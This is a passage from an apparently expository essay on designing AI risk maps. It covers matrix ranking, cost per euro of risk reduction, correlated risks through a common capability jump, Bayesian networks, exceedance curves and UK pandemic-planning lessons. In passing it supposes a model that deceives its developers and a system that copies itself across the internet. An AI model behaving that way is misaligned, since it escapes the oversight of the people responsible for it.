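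On a five-by-five matrix of this kind, with risks spread evenly over the logarithmic axes, 61% of random pairs differ in score by at least two points. When the scores differ by one point, the order is right 96% of the time, and an error can't exceed a factor of ten. If the user tosses a coin for ties, 92% of all pairs are in the right order. This is far better than you would expect from Cox's figure, partly because the matrix has nine possible scores instead of three colours.

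The calculation assumes that experts choose the right cells and that the risks are spread out. If most of them lie close to a diagonal of equal expected loss, their scores will be nearly the same, and the matrix will be of very little use for ranking them. The matrix also can't compensate for uneven bands, such as British probability bands paired with tenfold impact bands.

Plotting points inside the cells recovers some of the lost detail. Risk B would appear near the right edge of its column and Risk A near the left edge, so a reader would see that B is much more damaging. Pickering points out that someone who has numbers for both probability and impact doesn't need a matrix to rank risks. The chart is then useful for showing the ranking to other people.

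A third improvement is to define each band exactly and ask for more than one probability. Taggart and Wilke (2025) developed such a method for weather warnings at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. If the rules ignore any probability below 10%, a forecaster who gives a 9% chance each to moderate, severe and extreme rain issues no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Under the same rules, a forecaster who gives an 11% chance to moderate rain and none to anything worse does issue a warning.

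Taggart and Wilke solve this by asking for the probability of at least moderate, at least severe, and extreme rain. The forecaster marks one cell in each column, and the highest warning level among them applies. A map of AI risks could do the same for outages of at least one day, three days and a week. The experts in the MIT study already provided the numbers for this kind of map. They spread 100 points over five levels of harm, so adding up the points from a given level upwards gives the probability of at least that much harm.

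Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, defends the matrix as a practitioner, mainly because it keeps a discussion on track and focuses attention on the worst risks. Talbot argues that whether a risk comes third or fourth on a top-ten list rarely matters, and that choosing what to do about it is the risk manager's job. This defence is reasonable for a matrix used in a workshop but weaker for a published one, whose readers weren't at the workshop and may take the colours as a list of spending priorities.

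### Ranking risks and ranking actions

Even an accurate ranking of risks by expected loss can give the wrong order of priority, because priority also depends on how much each risk can be reduced for the same money. Suppose one risk has an expected loss of 10 and another has an expected loss of 4. The best available measure against the first would cut its expected loss by 5%, or 0.5. A measure that costs the same would cut the second's by half, or 2, so the money is better spent on the smaller risk.

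Wall argues that a manager should choose the options that reduce risk the most within the budget. The table therefore adds the effect and cost of one measure to each of the three AI risk drivers from the first section. All the figures are invented.

| Risk driver | Expected loss | Measure | Loss avoided | Cost | Avoided per €1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud wave | €1 billion | Public warnings that cut the risk by 3% | €30 million | €15 million | €2 |
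| Provider outage | €200 million | Backup contracts that halve the risk | €100 million | €25 million | €4 |
| Grid attack | €200 million | Defences that cut the risk by a quarter | €50 million | €10 million | €5 |

The fraud wave has by far the highest expected loss, but the measure against it avoids the least loss per euro. With €35 million, the government should pay for the backup contracts and the grid defences. With only €25 million, it should pay for the backup contracts alone, which avoid €100 million in expected losses. The grid defences have the best return per euro, but combining them with the warnings would also cost €25 million and avoid only €80 million.

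Real decisions are more complicated because one measure can reduce several risks. In the example with expected losses of 10 and 4, a measure that cut both by 15% would reduce the total by 2.1 if the losses don't overlap, slightly more than the reduction of 2 from halving the smaller risk. Someone who looked for the best response to each risk separately could easily miss such a measure.

Some measures are so cheap that the ranking hardly matters. Talbot describes a leaking pipe in an office kitchen that scores low on the matrix because the likely injury is minor, but calling a plumber is still worthwhile. Pickering cites British and Swedish workplace guidance that takes this further by encouraging people to move straight from identifying hazards to deciding what to do about them. The Swedish guidance reserved detailed assessment mainly for cases where no control was obvious. A hospital with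 no offline copy of its patient records, for example, can make one without first deciding whether AI-assisted attackers are a bigger threat than faulty updates.

### Asking experts what they could prevent

The Council on Foreign Relations took a step in this direction in its survey for 2026, which for the first time asked respondents where they saw promising opportunities to prevent or manage conflict. According to Stares, 336 experts made suggestions in two categories: conflicts where the United States has exceptional leverage over one of the parties, and those where it could support international peace efforts.

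The answers differed from the risk ranking. Only five of the ten top-tier conflicts appeared among the leading opportunities. Thirty experts named the war in Sudan, a second-tier risk, while 20 named the West Bank and ten named North Korea, both in the top tier. Eight named the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is in the third tier. The AI-enabled cyberattack, a top-tier risk, wasn't among the published opportunities.

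That doesn't mean little can be done about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The experts were asked about leverage and peace efforts, which are better suited to a war between known parties than to an attack by an unidentified group. Repairing software faster or keeping manual controls for a power station would reduce the danger without any diplomacy. The counts also record only how many experts mentioned an opportunity, not how much it would achieve or cost.

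The makers of an AI risk map could adapt the idea by asking experts to name one measure for each entry and estimate its cost, how long it would take, and how far it would lower the probability or the loss. The MIT study came close, but its experts didn't have to name the measures or estimate their cost. The people best placed to answer may not be the people who rated the risks. For example, a specialist in AI-enabled attacks may know how likely an attack is, while the engineers who run the grid know what it would cost to keep the power on.

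## How can a map show AI risks that trigger each other or strike together?

A point on a risk map doesn't show how one risk relates to the others. A map of unrelated risks could look identical to a map of risks that would all happen at once. The difference matters to a government that has enough emergency staff for one crisis but not for five.

### Three relations between risks

One risk can trigger another. In an example from the World Economic Forum, AI replaces workers, which increases inequality, and the inequality makes society more polarised. This can also happen very quickly. In another of the Forum's examples, an automated early-warning system misreads a missile test, and an adversary's AI system responds before any leader can step in. Preventing one risk therefore also prevents some of the harm from the risks it would trigger.

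Several risks can also share a common cause that makes them all more likely at the same time. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, that one AI model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development. None of these has to trigger the others. Stopping the cyberattacks would not slow the weapons development, but a safeguard built into the model could reduce all three risks.

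Two harms can do more damage together than they would separately. The World Economic Forum notes that misinformation weakens the response to a crisis. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on hospital computers would cost €2 billion and a wave of fake official messages would cost €1 billion. If both happened at once, the fake messages could send patients to hospitals that can't treat them, and the total might be €8 billion instead of €3 billion.

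The extra €5 billion matters more the more often the two risks coincide. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, both happen 1% of the time, and the extra loss adds €0.05 billion to an expected loss of €0.3 billion. If both happen 5% of the time, it adds €0.25 billion, which nearly doubles the expected loss.

Harms can also overlap, so that their combined damage is less than the sum of what each would do alone. If a power cut has already shut down a hospital's computers, another failure can't shut them down again. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018) describes research on power grids in which the most damaging single failure largely determined the total damage when several parts failed together.

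### Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each

The combined chance of catastrophe from the 18 risks that the Delphi experts put above 10% depends almost entirely on how those risks are related.

Suppose a map has 18 risks, each with a 10% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9^18, or about 15%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 85%. If they always occur together, that chance is only 10%.

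Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a capability jump, a sudden large improvement in what AI systems can do. The jump would raise the chance of each risk to 30%. Without it, each risk has a 5% chance. Apart from this common cause, the risks are independent. The overall probability of each one is still 10%:

(0.20 × 30%) + (0.80 × 5%) = 10%

All 18 points therefore stay exactly where they were on the map, but the chance of several catastrophes changes a great deal.

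| Relation between the 18 risks | None happens | At least one | Five or more | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15% | 85% | 3% | 1.8 |
| Possible capability jump | 32% | 68% | 13% | 1.8 |
| Always together | 90% | 10% | 10% | 1.8 |

Every row has the same average number of catastrophes, so the expected loss is also the same if the losses simply add up. Compared with independent risks, the possible capability jump makes five years without a catastrophe about twice as likely, but also makes five or more catastrophes more than four times as likely.

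When risks share a cause, one catastrophe is also evidence that others may follow. If a particular risk occurs, the chance that the jump has happened rises from 20% to 60%, and the chance of each of the other risks doubles to 20%. If a second risk occurs, the chance of the jump rises to 90%. An observer could easily conclude that the first catastrophe triggered the second, even though preventing the first would not have prevented the second.

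The common cause may also be the best place to intervene. Halving the chance of the jump would lower every risk from 10% to 7.5% and the average number of catastrophes from 1.8 to 1.35. Eliminating one of the 18 risks would lower the average only to 1.7.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real danger. Saeri and colleagues did not assess the joint probability. They expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated, and they warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe from their results. Even with correlation, though, that chance can't be lower than the chance of the most likely single risk. If the experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is right, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the 24 risks is at least 21.5%.

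### Notes and arrows

The simplest remedy is to add a written warning. In its 2020 edition, for example, the ECB warned that risk drivers can trigger one another, but the warning didn't identify which drivers were linked.

A map can use arrows to connect AI risks that trigger each other or strike together. The mapmakers have to judge which risk triggers which, and how strong a link must be to get an arrow. If they draw every conceivable link, the chart will be unreadable.

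Risks that share a cause need a mark other than an arrow, such as the same symbol next to every risk that a jump in AI capabilities would make more likely. An arrow from cyberattacks to weapons development would wrongly suggest that preventing the attacks would also slow weapons development.

### What the World Economic Forum's lines mean

The World Economic Forum draws a separate map of links between its 33 global risks. It says each respondent saw ten randomly selected risks and, for each one, chose up to five others it was likely to trigger. In the latest survey, 934 people answered this part, so at most about 280 of them considered any given risk.

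A thicker line on this map means more people named the link. It doesn't show how much one risk raises the probability of another. Most respondents might name a link that raises a risk's probability from 10% to 11%, while only a few specialists know of one that raises it to 50%.

The Forum leaves out links that fewer than 25% of respondents named. That threshold is not very high, since respondents who used all five choices at random would name any given link about 16% of the time.

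The size of each risk's circle reflects links in both directions. In the World Economic Forum's survey, inequality was the most interconnected risk for the second year running, closely followed by an economic downturn. Inequality could rank first because it triggers many other risks or because many other risks make it worse. A government choosing where to intervene would need to know which, because reducing inequality would prevent other harms only if inequality helps cause them.

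The Forum's map for "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" links AI to 13 of the other 32 risks, including unemployment, misinformation, cyber insecurity, crime, and disruptions to critical infrastructure. This makes AI look like a shared cause of many familiar dangers, which is probably right. But some of the links may exist only because the categories overlap. A fake video, for example, can count as both an adverse outcome of AI and disinformation.

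### A cross-impact matrix with two AI risks

A cross-impact matrix replaces the lines with numbers. It lists the same risks down the side and along the top, and each cell shows how much one risk would change the probability of another. According to the Millennium Project's *Futures Research Methodology*, Gordon and Hayward programmed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1968, using impact scores from −10 to +10. A negative score means one event makes another less likely. For example, an early AI accident might prevent later ones if governments responded with stricter rules.

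Gordon and Hayward's program picked an event at random, decided by chance whether it happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the events it affected. It continued until it had decided every event, then repeated the whole process many times and counted the results.

Suppose a two-year map gives a 10% chance to the theft of a leading AI model and a 20% chance to a major AI-enabled cyberattack. Experts judge that the chance of an attack would rise to 60% if thieves obtained the model. The chance of both is then 10% × 60% = 6%, three times the 2% expected if the two were independent. Subtraction gives the chances of theft alone (4%), an attack alone (14%) and neither (76%).

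| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| No theft | 14% | 76% | 90% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The table also gives the probability of a theft if there is an attack. The chance of an attack is 20%, and the chance of both an attack and a theft is 6%, so the chance of a theft given an attack is 30%. This is three times the original 10%, although the attack doesn't cause the theft. Experts therefore need to know whether a cell is about causes or evidence. An expert asked how far an attack would *cause* a theft may be right to answer "not at all", but one asked how likely a theft is, given an attack, has to answer 30% to be consistent with the rest of the table.

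Some combinations of answers are impossible. If the experts had put the theft at 40% and left their other estimates alone, the chance of both the theft and an attack would be 24%, more than the 20% chance of an attack of any kind. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out the requirements for a consistent set of probabilities and express misgivings about how analysts were using the method. They also give limits on the chance that several events all happen or that none do. These limits could replace the repeated simulations.

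Analysts can also count the same danger twice. Take a simplified version of Gordon and Hayward's procedure, in which a theft has a 10% chance of happening and raises the chance of an attack from 20% to 60%, and nothing else changes. The average chance of an attack is 24% when the program simulates the theft first and 20% when it simulates the attack first. If both orders are equally likely, attacks happen in about 22% of runs. If the experts' 20% estimate already allowed for a possible theft, the simulation counts that danger twice. To avoid this, it should start from the chance of an attack *without* a theft, which is 14/90, or about 16%.

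### How many links would experts have to judge?

The 24 risks in the Delphi study form 276 pairs, and because either risk in a pair could trigger the other, there are 552 possible links. An expert who spent one minute on each link would need more than nine hours, and few people know enough about both environmental harm and AI-enabled weapons to judge how one affects the other. Two harms may also become much worse only when a third is present, and 24 risks can form 2,024 groups of three.

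The World Economic Forum reduces the work by giving each person only ten risks and asking for choices instead of probabilities. But the result shows people's opinions, and nobody can calculate a joint probability from it.

Asking about common causes is a more promising shortcut for an AI risk map. The Delphi experts already estimated the overall probability of catastrophe from each risk. To add a capability jump, they would need to estimate the chance of the jump and the chance of catastrophe from each risk if the jump happened. That is 25 new numbers, because the probabilities without the jump can be calculated from the others.

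### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. The example with 18 risks is a small Bayesian network with an arrow from the capability jump to each risk. It needs only 37 probabilities, one for the jump and two for each risk, while a full list of the combinations of 18 risks would have 262,144 rows.

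Software calculates joint probabilities by multiplying along the arrows. For example, the chance that two particular risks both happen has two parts:

- with the jump: 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 1.8%
- without the jump: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.2%

The total is 2%, twice what it would be if the risks were independent. The same network can also show one risk triggering another, for example with an arrow from model theft to cyberattacks.

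The modeller's most important judgements are about which arrows to leave out. A modeller who draws no arrows between the 18 risks assumes that the capability jump is the only reason they tend to occur together. If the risks also depended on the same cloud provider, the network would underestimate the chance of a very bad year.

A standard Bayesian network needs 32 probabilities for an event with five direct causes and 1,024 for one with ten, so modellers have to be selective about which causes they include. It also can't contain loops, yet the World Economic Forum expects some AI risks to reinforce themselves, for example when governments respond to instability with surveillance. A modeller would have to split such a loop into periods, so that unrest in 2027 leads to surveillance in 2028, which leads to more unrest in 2029.

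### Do network models match real events?

The best-known difficulty with links between risks is that there is little data on them. Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) tried to get around this in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* by combining expert opinion with a record of past events.

The researchers started with the World Economic Forum's 2013 report. For that report, more than 1,000 experts scored the likelihood of 50 global risks over the next decade, and each named up to ten pairs that influenced each other. The researchers treated two risks as linked if even one expert had named the pair, which gave 515 links out of a possible 1,225. They then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to record which risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012.

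In their model, an inactive risk can become active by itself or because a linked risk that is already active triggers it. The researchers chose the strengths of these effects, and how long risks stay active, to match the historical record as closely as possible. They then compared the result with a version that had no links.

The model with links fitted the recorded history better. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit where values closer to zero are better, was −415.6, compared with −420.1 without links. The history was therefore about 90 times as probable under the model with links. The difference was significant at the 1% level, even allowing for the extra parameter.

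This is evidence that links between risks matter, but not that the model can predict events. Szymanski and colleagues compared the models on the same events they had used to fit them. The experts had also lived through those years before scoring the risks, so hindsight may partly explain why the study found their likelihoods to be excellent estimates. To test the model's predictions, researchers would need to fit it to one period and check its forecasts against a later one. The 50 risks also did not include AI.

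In the study, giving more weight to links that more experts had named did not improve the fit, which is a reason not to read too much into the thicker lines on the Forum's current map. The researchers also found that experts' likelihood scores mixed the chance that a risk arises by itself with the chance that another risk sets it off. This mixing causes the double counting in the model theft example.

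The study also ranked risks by "contagion potential", the average number of other risks that each would set off. Cyberattacks were quite likely to arise by themselves but had low contagion potential, so a risk's probability is not always a good guide to its influence. But four of the five most contagious risks were also among the five most likely, partly because the model assumes that more likely risks stay active for longer and so have more time to set off others.

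Niu and colleagues extended the work to the Forum's reports for 2013 to 2017. They report that the model with links had outperformed 60 alternatives on the historical data. They also describe a test on simulated fires spreading between houses, with histories of 100 to 6,400 time steps. The method recovered the true strength of the links more accurately as the history got longer. The test shows the method works when its assumptions are right, but the real record of global risks covered only 156 months, close to the short end of that range.

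For each of the five years, Niu and colleagues calculated where the network would settle in the long run if nobody intervened. Governments and companies do intervene, so later events can't easily confirm or refute these results. The Forum's list of risks also changes, which makes checking harder. For example, severe income disparity was on the lists for 2013 and 2014 but not on the next three.

### Pathways between AI risks

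Recent work on AI has focused on how one step could lead to the next. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws flowcharts for six dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each flowchart runs from a source of danger, such as a model that can help design a weapon, through an event to the final harm.

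Chin also separates first-order effects from second-order effects, which researchers often neglect. If AI caused mass unemployment, for example, political instability could follow. A map with separate points for unemployment and instability would need an arrow between them, or readers might think the two called for unrelated measures.

*Expert Assessment* (2025) applies a similar approach to AI's effects on the environment. It starts with the economic, political and technical conditions that shape AI, then traces how AI could spread environmental harm, including through feedback loops. Its main claim is that the largest harms would come less from AI's electricity and water use than from its interactions with the rest of the economy and with nature. If so, a mapmaker who looked only at data centres would place environmental harm too low.

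*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts AI risks into misuse by people, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and systemic effects of AI on society, but predicts that most real cases will combine them. For example, a criminal might misuse a model that was also deceiving its developers, who had skipped safety tests because of competition.

This work can help mapmakers decide which arrows to draw, but it doesn't establish how strong the links are. Chin's flowcharts contain no probabilities. Chin compares each danger with a historical precedent, which shows that something similar has happened, but not how often one step leads to the next. Only the network studies compared their links with recorded events, and their list of risks left out AI.

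### Are link estimates just guesses added to guesses?

A sceptic could reasonably say that experts already struggle to estimate the chance of one AI catastrophe, and that asking them to estimate hundreds of links between risks will only add more guesses. The software would then turn these guesses into a joint probability with several decimal places, which readers might trust more than the map because it came from a model. Errors could also add up, since a pathway of five uncertain steps is usually much more uncertain than any one step.

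The usual reply is that leaving out the links is also a guess, because anyone who multiplies the probabilities on a map is assuming that the risks are independent. That is probably one of the worst assumptions to make about AI risks, because many of them depend on the same few models and the same progress in capabilities.

Whether a map needs to show links between risks depends on what it is for. An official can judge whether fraud is more likely than a grid attack without links, but needs them to decide how many emergencies to prepare for at once. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of happening and nothing is known about their links, the chance that five or more will happen could be anywhere from 0% to 36%, which is too wide a range to plan with.

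Even a rough estimate of a common cause can narrow the range. Suppose the experts agree on a 20% chance of a capability jump but disagree about its effect, and every risk still has a 10% chance overall. If the jump raises each risk to only 20%, the chance of five or more catastrophes is about 6%. If it raises each risk to 40%, the chance is about 18%. Even if the experts never settle on a figure within this range, the chance is at least twice the 3% that applies if the risks are independent.

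A full matrix of 552 links is much harder to defend, because most of the numbers would rest on little evidence and nobody could check them all. It would be better for an AI risk map to include estimates for one or two common causes, arrows for the few triggers that experts can explain step by step, and joint probabilities given as ranges. A link is worth studying further if a plausible change to it would alter which measure the government should fund.

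## How should a map show unlikely but extreme AI harms?

A single AI risk driver can cause anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe. Thieves who steal a leading AI model might fail to get it running, use it for fraud or use it to build a weapon. A map with one point for "model theft" can show only one of these outcomes or their average, and either choice can mislead readers.

### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

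The usual alternative goes back to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each scenario *s* has a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

The table applies this to the theft of an AI model within two years, using invented figures.

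| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Chance of at least this loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thieves can't run the model, and the developer pays for a clean-up | 6% | €10 million | 10% | €0.0006 billion |
| Criminals use the model for fraud | 3% | €1 billion | 4% | €0.03 billion |
| Attackers use it to disable infrastructure in several countries | 0.9% | €50 billion | 1% | €0.45 billion |
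| Terrorists use it to build a biological weapon | 0.1% | €2,000 billion | 0.1% | €2 billion |

The fourth column adds up the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting it against the losses gives an exceedance curve, which Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. It shows the chance that losses reach or exceed each level. Here the curve starts at 10%, the chance of any theft, and falls to 0.1% at €2,000 billion. The four scenarios give a staircase, which an analyst can smooth because each scenario stands for a range of similar events.

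A single point would leave out most of this information. The average loss from a theft is about €25 billion, but nine out of ten thefts would cost €1 billion or less, and no scenario costs close to the average. A point for the most likely scenario would show a loss of €10 million and omit almost all of the expected loss.

Expected loss has a similar weakness. The table's total of €2.48 billion equals the expected loss from an 80% chance of a fraud wave costing €3.1 billion. But the fraud wave's curve ends at €3.1 billion, while the curve for model theft continues to a loss that could ruin a country. This is why Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability *times* consequence and prefer probability *and* consequence. Paté-Cornell (2025) still takes this approach in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describing risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

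One curve may still suggest too much certainty, so Kaplan and Garrick recommend drawing a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. For example, experts might be 50% confident that the chance of losing at least €50 billion is no more than 1%, and 90% confident that it is no more than 4%. The curves show how uncertain the experts are, which matters most in the tail, where they have the least evidence.

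No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a category called "other" for scenarios nobody has thought of. They argue that analysts can estimate its probability like any other, starting from the fact that no such event has happened yet. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the record. Suppose officials consider it equally likely that the yearly chance of an unforeseen AI disaster is 1% or 10%. Five years without a disaster would lower their confidence in the 10% figure from 50% to 38%, while fifty years would lower it to below 1%. Highly capable AI has a short record, and the absence of a disaster with older models is weak evidence about newer ones.

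### How much of the expected loss is in the tail?

The Delphi study of 272 experts gives a sense of how much the tail can matter. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and a catastrophe on the study's financial scale costs at least $100 billion. The tail therefore contributes at least $21.5 billion to the expected loss:

0.215 × $100 billion = $21.5 billion

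Now suppose that every other outcome costs $10 billion, the most that the "severe" level allows. Together, these outcomes add only $7.85 billion:

0.785 × $10 billion = $7.85 billion

The tail then accounts for 21.5 / (21.5 + 7.85), or about 73%, of the expected loss. This is a minimum, because the other outcomes would usually cost less than $10 billion and a catastrophe could cost far more than $100 billion. If the average catastrophe cost $1 trillion, the tail's share would be over 96%. By the same method, the tail accounts for more than half of the expected loss whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 9%, which includes all 18 risks that the experts put above 10%.

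The calculation treats every catastrophe as a financial one, but experts may have been thinking of deaths or political harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that the severity levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. For example, a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, the threshold for "catastrophic".

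The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. If experts counted losses in the gap as "severe", the other outcomes could cost up to $100 billion each. If they counted them as "catastrophic", a catastrophe could cost little more than $10 billion. Either way, the guaranteed share falls from 73% to 21.5%. The true share is probably much higher, because it would be that low only if every loss were at the least favourable end of its level.

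### Categories without limits

The study's top level for physical harm starts at one million deaths and has no upper limit, so a pandemic that killed two million people would get the same score as human extinction, which would kill about 4,000 times as many and leave nobody to recover. The British scale reaches its top fatality score at just over 1,000 deaths.

Estimates can also look more contradictory than they are when they are based on different thresholds for "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The higher threshold is one reason these figures are so far below 21.5%, though different people also answered. Mapmakers could avoid this confusion by continuing in tenfold steps above one million deaths and giving extinction its own level.

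The lowest band on the probability axis can also group together risks with very different probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table of radiation risks from moving spent nuclear fuel 1,000 miles by train. The chance that an accident exposes at least one person to a small dose is about 1 in 85,000. The chance that it exposes at least 100,000 people to a dose 100,000 times as large is about 1 in 3.5 billion. Both would fall in the British band for probabilities below 0.2%, although the first is about 40,000 times as likely as the second.

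Officials can set a minimum probability for the lowest band and leave out risks below it. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the government's 2019 assessment left out any risk whose probability over one to two years was below 1 in 100,000. This keeps the list manageable, but it can also remove risks with a high expected loss. In a country of 70 million people, a 1 in 200,000 chance of human extinction equals about 350 expected deaths. The 2019 minimum would exclude that risk but include a 5% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which equals 50 expected deaths.

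### What the UK learned from its pandemic scenarios

The UK's planning before COVID-19 shows the risk of using one worst-case scenario to represent a wide range of events. The 2019 assessment had two scenarios for human infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that would infect half the population and kill 820,000 people, and a new disease other than influenza that would infect about 2,000 people and kill 200.

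UK risk assessments had no scenario for a pandemic caused by anything other than influenza. The government's 2017 public risk register projected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. By November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021).

The government's highest-rated risk was an extreme harm, pandemic influenza, with an estimated 3% chance each year. COVID-19 killed far fewer people than the influenza scenario assumed. But planners lacked a scenario that called for the right preparations. The influenza scenario assumed that the disease would spread whatever the government did, so planning concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The smaller scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak. Neither gave officials a reason to build a testing and tracing system for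 millions of people. Emma Reed, a health official responsible for pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or "track and trace" with her.

In its first report, the Inquiry named reliance on a single scenario as the first of five major flaws in the UK's risk assessments. It rejected the defence that COVID-19 was unforeseeable, because outbreaks of the related diseases SARS and MERS had already shown that another coronavirus could emerge. It also recommended giving less weight to likelihood, because governments need to plan for unlikely events too.

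The House of Lords committee reached similar conclusions about extreme risks in general. It found that the government's process was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks, and that scoring likelihood and impact could create false confidence in the resulting priorities. It wanted the government to rely less on forecasting individual risks and build general resilience, so the country could cope with emergencies nobody had predicted.

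Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. She thought it more sensible to build capabilities that officials could adapt quickly. This is a reasonable argument against writing fifty scenarios, but not against adding a third for a severe disease that spreads differently from influenza.

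In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report. The 2022 assessment then included more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, and departments were asked to consider vulnerable groups. The Inquiry welcomed the new scenarios but said in 2024 that the work still seemed unfinished. The 2026 matrix still plots reasonable worst-case scenarios.

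Nobody can know how many lives better scenarios would have saved, and the Inquiry had the benefit of hindsight. Still, the lesson for AI is that scenarios should differ in the response they require as well as in their severity. If the only extreme scenario on an AI map were a system copying itself across the internet, officials might prepare to disconnect computers. This preparation would help little if the dangerous system already ran hospitals and power stations that couldn't operate without it.

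Responding to an emergency can also cause harm. In 2022 a government board noted that the UK had never fully assessed the risks of measures such as lockdowns. The 2020 lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in UK GDP between February and April of that year. An entry for an AI emergency should include the harm from shutting down systems that people depend on.

### Curves or a separate list

Exceedance curves are the most informative remedy, and mapmakers could draw rough ones from the Delphi experts' answers. But a chart with 24 curves would be unreadable, and many readers misunderstand logarithmic axes. A simpler version would give each AI risk driver two connected points, one for a typical outcome and one for an extreme one. In the model theft example, the points could be a 4% chance of losing at least €1 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing at least €2,000 billion.

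If extreme risks had a separate list, they wouldn't have to compete with floods and strikes for a place on the matrix. The Inquiry argues that emergencies affecting the whole of society belong in a "wholly different category" because they can spiral in ways that others don't. The House of Lords committee defines extreme risks as high-impact events that would cause widespread damage to society and undermine the government's main objectives. This definition doesn't mention probability, so a risk wouldn't drop off the list just because experts thought it unlikely or couldn't agree on how likely it was.

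The list would need some other test for entry, or it would fill up with any harm people could imagine. Officials could require a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen, with evidence for each step. They would also have to make someone responsible for acting on the list. Otherwise a minister could easily read it and do nothing, as can happen with the British government's separate publication on chronic risks.

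### Limits on tolerable probability

Some industries limit how likely a given level of harm may be. Saeri and colleagues write that many frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", citing American guidelines on dam safety. A chart with an exceedance curve can also show such a limit as a line. Suppose a government tolerates at most a 5% chance of losing at least €1 billion, a 0.5% chance of losing at least €50 billion and a 0.01% chance of losing at least €2,000 billion. Model theft, with chances of 4%, 1% and 0.1%, meets the first limit but exceeds the other two. The government would then have to reduce that risk, even if another risk had a higher expected loss.

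Kaplan and Garrick would object that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable by itself. Even a risk below the limit is not worth taking if a cheap measure would remove it, and large enough benefits may justify a risk above the limit. A developer could argue, for instance, that a model will save more lives through medical research than it endangers. One answer is that the people in danger are often not the ones who benefit, so a limit protects those who had no say in the decision.

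In practice, it is hard to check whether an AI risk meets the limit. Dam engineers can use records of many dams, including some that failed. If AI experts' estimates range from 0.001% to 1%, the government can't apply a limit of 0.01% unless it has also decided who must prove that the risk is above or below it.

### Precaution

Precaution means acting against a serious or irreversible harm before anyone has a reliable probability for it. It often requires the developer to show that a system is safe enough, rather than the government to show that it is dangerous. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk that nobody knows how to reduce may call for restricting deployment or pausing development of the most advanced models.

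The case for precaution is strongest when waiting for evidence would mean waiting for the catastrophe, but caution has risks of its own. Critics of a major American reactor study argued that it could not be trusted because it might have missed important scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick replied that whatever a country did instead of building reactors would also have consequences nobody had listed. A pause in AI development could delay medical treatments or give an advantage to a country that didn't pause. An analysis should include these risks too, but they don't cancel out the danger of continuing if a pause would at worst cause a delay and continuing could cause irreversible harm.

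Many precautions are much cheaper than a pause, and a break-even probability can help officials judge them. Suppose better security for AI models costs €20 million and would halve the chance of a €2,000 billion disaster. On expected loss alone, the security is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 50,000. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 0.1% or 1% can still agree to buy it, because both estimates are well above that threshold.

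### When tiny probabilities dominate the ranking

The same arithmetic can produce absurd results. If the possible loss were a million times larger, the security measure would be worth buying at a probability of 1 in 50 billion, and nobody could gather evidence to determine whether the true chance was above or below that. Suppose someone adds an AI disaster to the map with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity. That is about eight expected deaths if we count only people alive today. If we also count ten million billion people who might otherwise live in the future, it is ten million expected deaths, and the entry outranks almost everything else on the map. Someone else could then displace it by imagining an even larger loss.

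Excluding very small probabilities would prevent this, but the result would depend on how the mapmakers divide up the risks. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, a risk with a 1 in 20,000 chance stays on the map. If the mapmakers split it into ten equally likely variants, each has a 1 in 200,000 chance and all ten are excluded. Officials should therefore apply any cut-off to the combined risk before splitting it.

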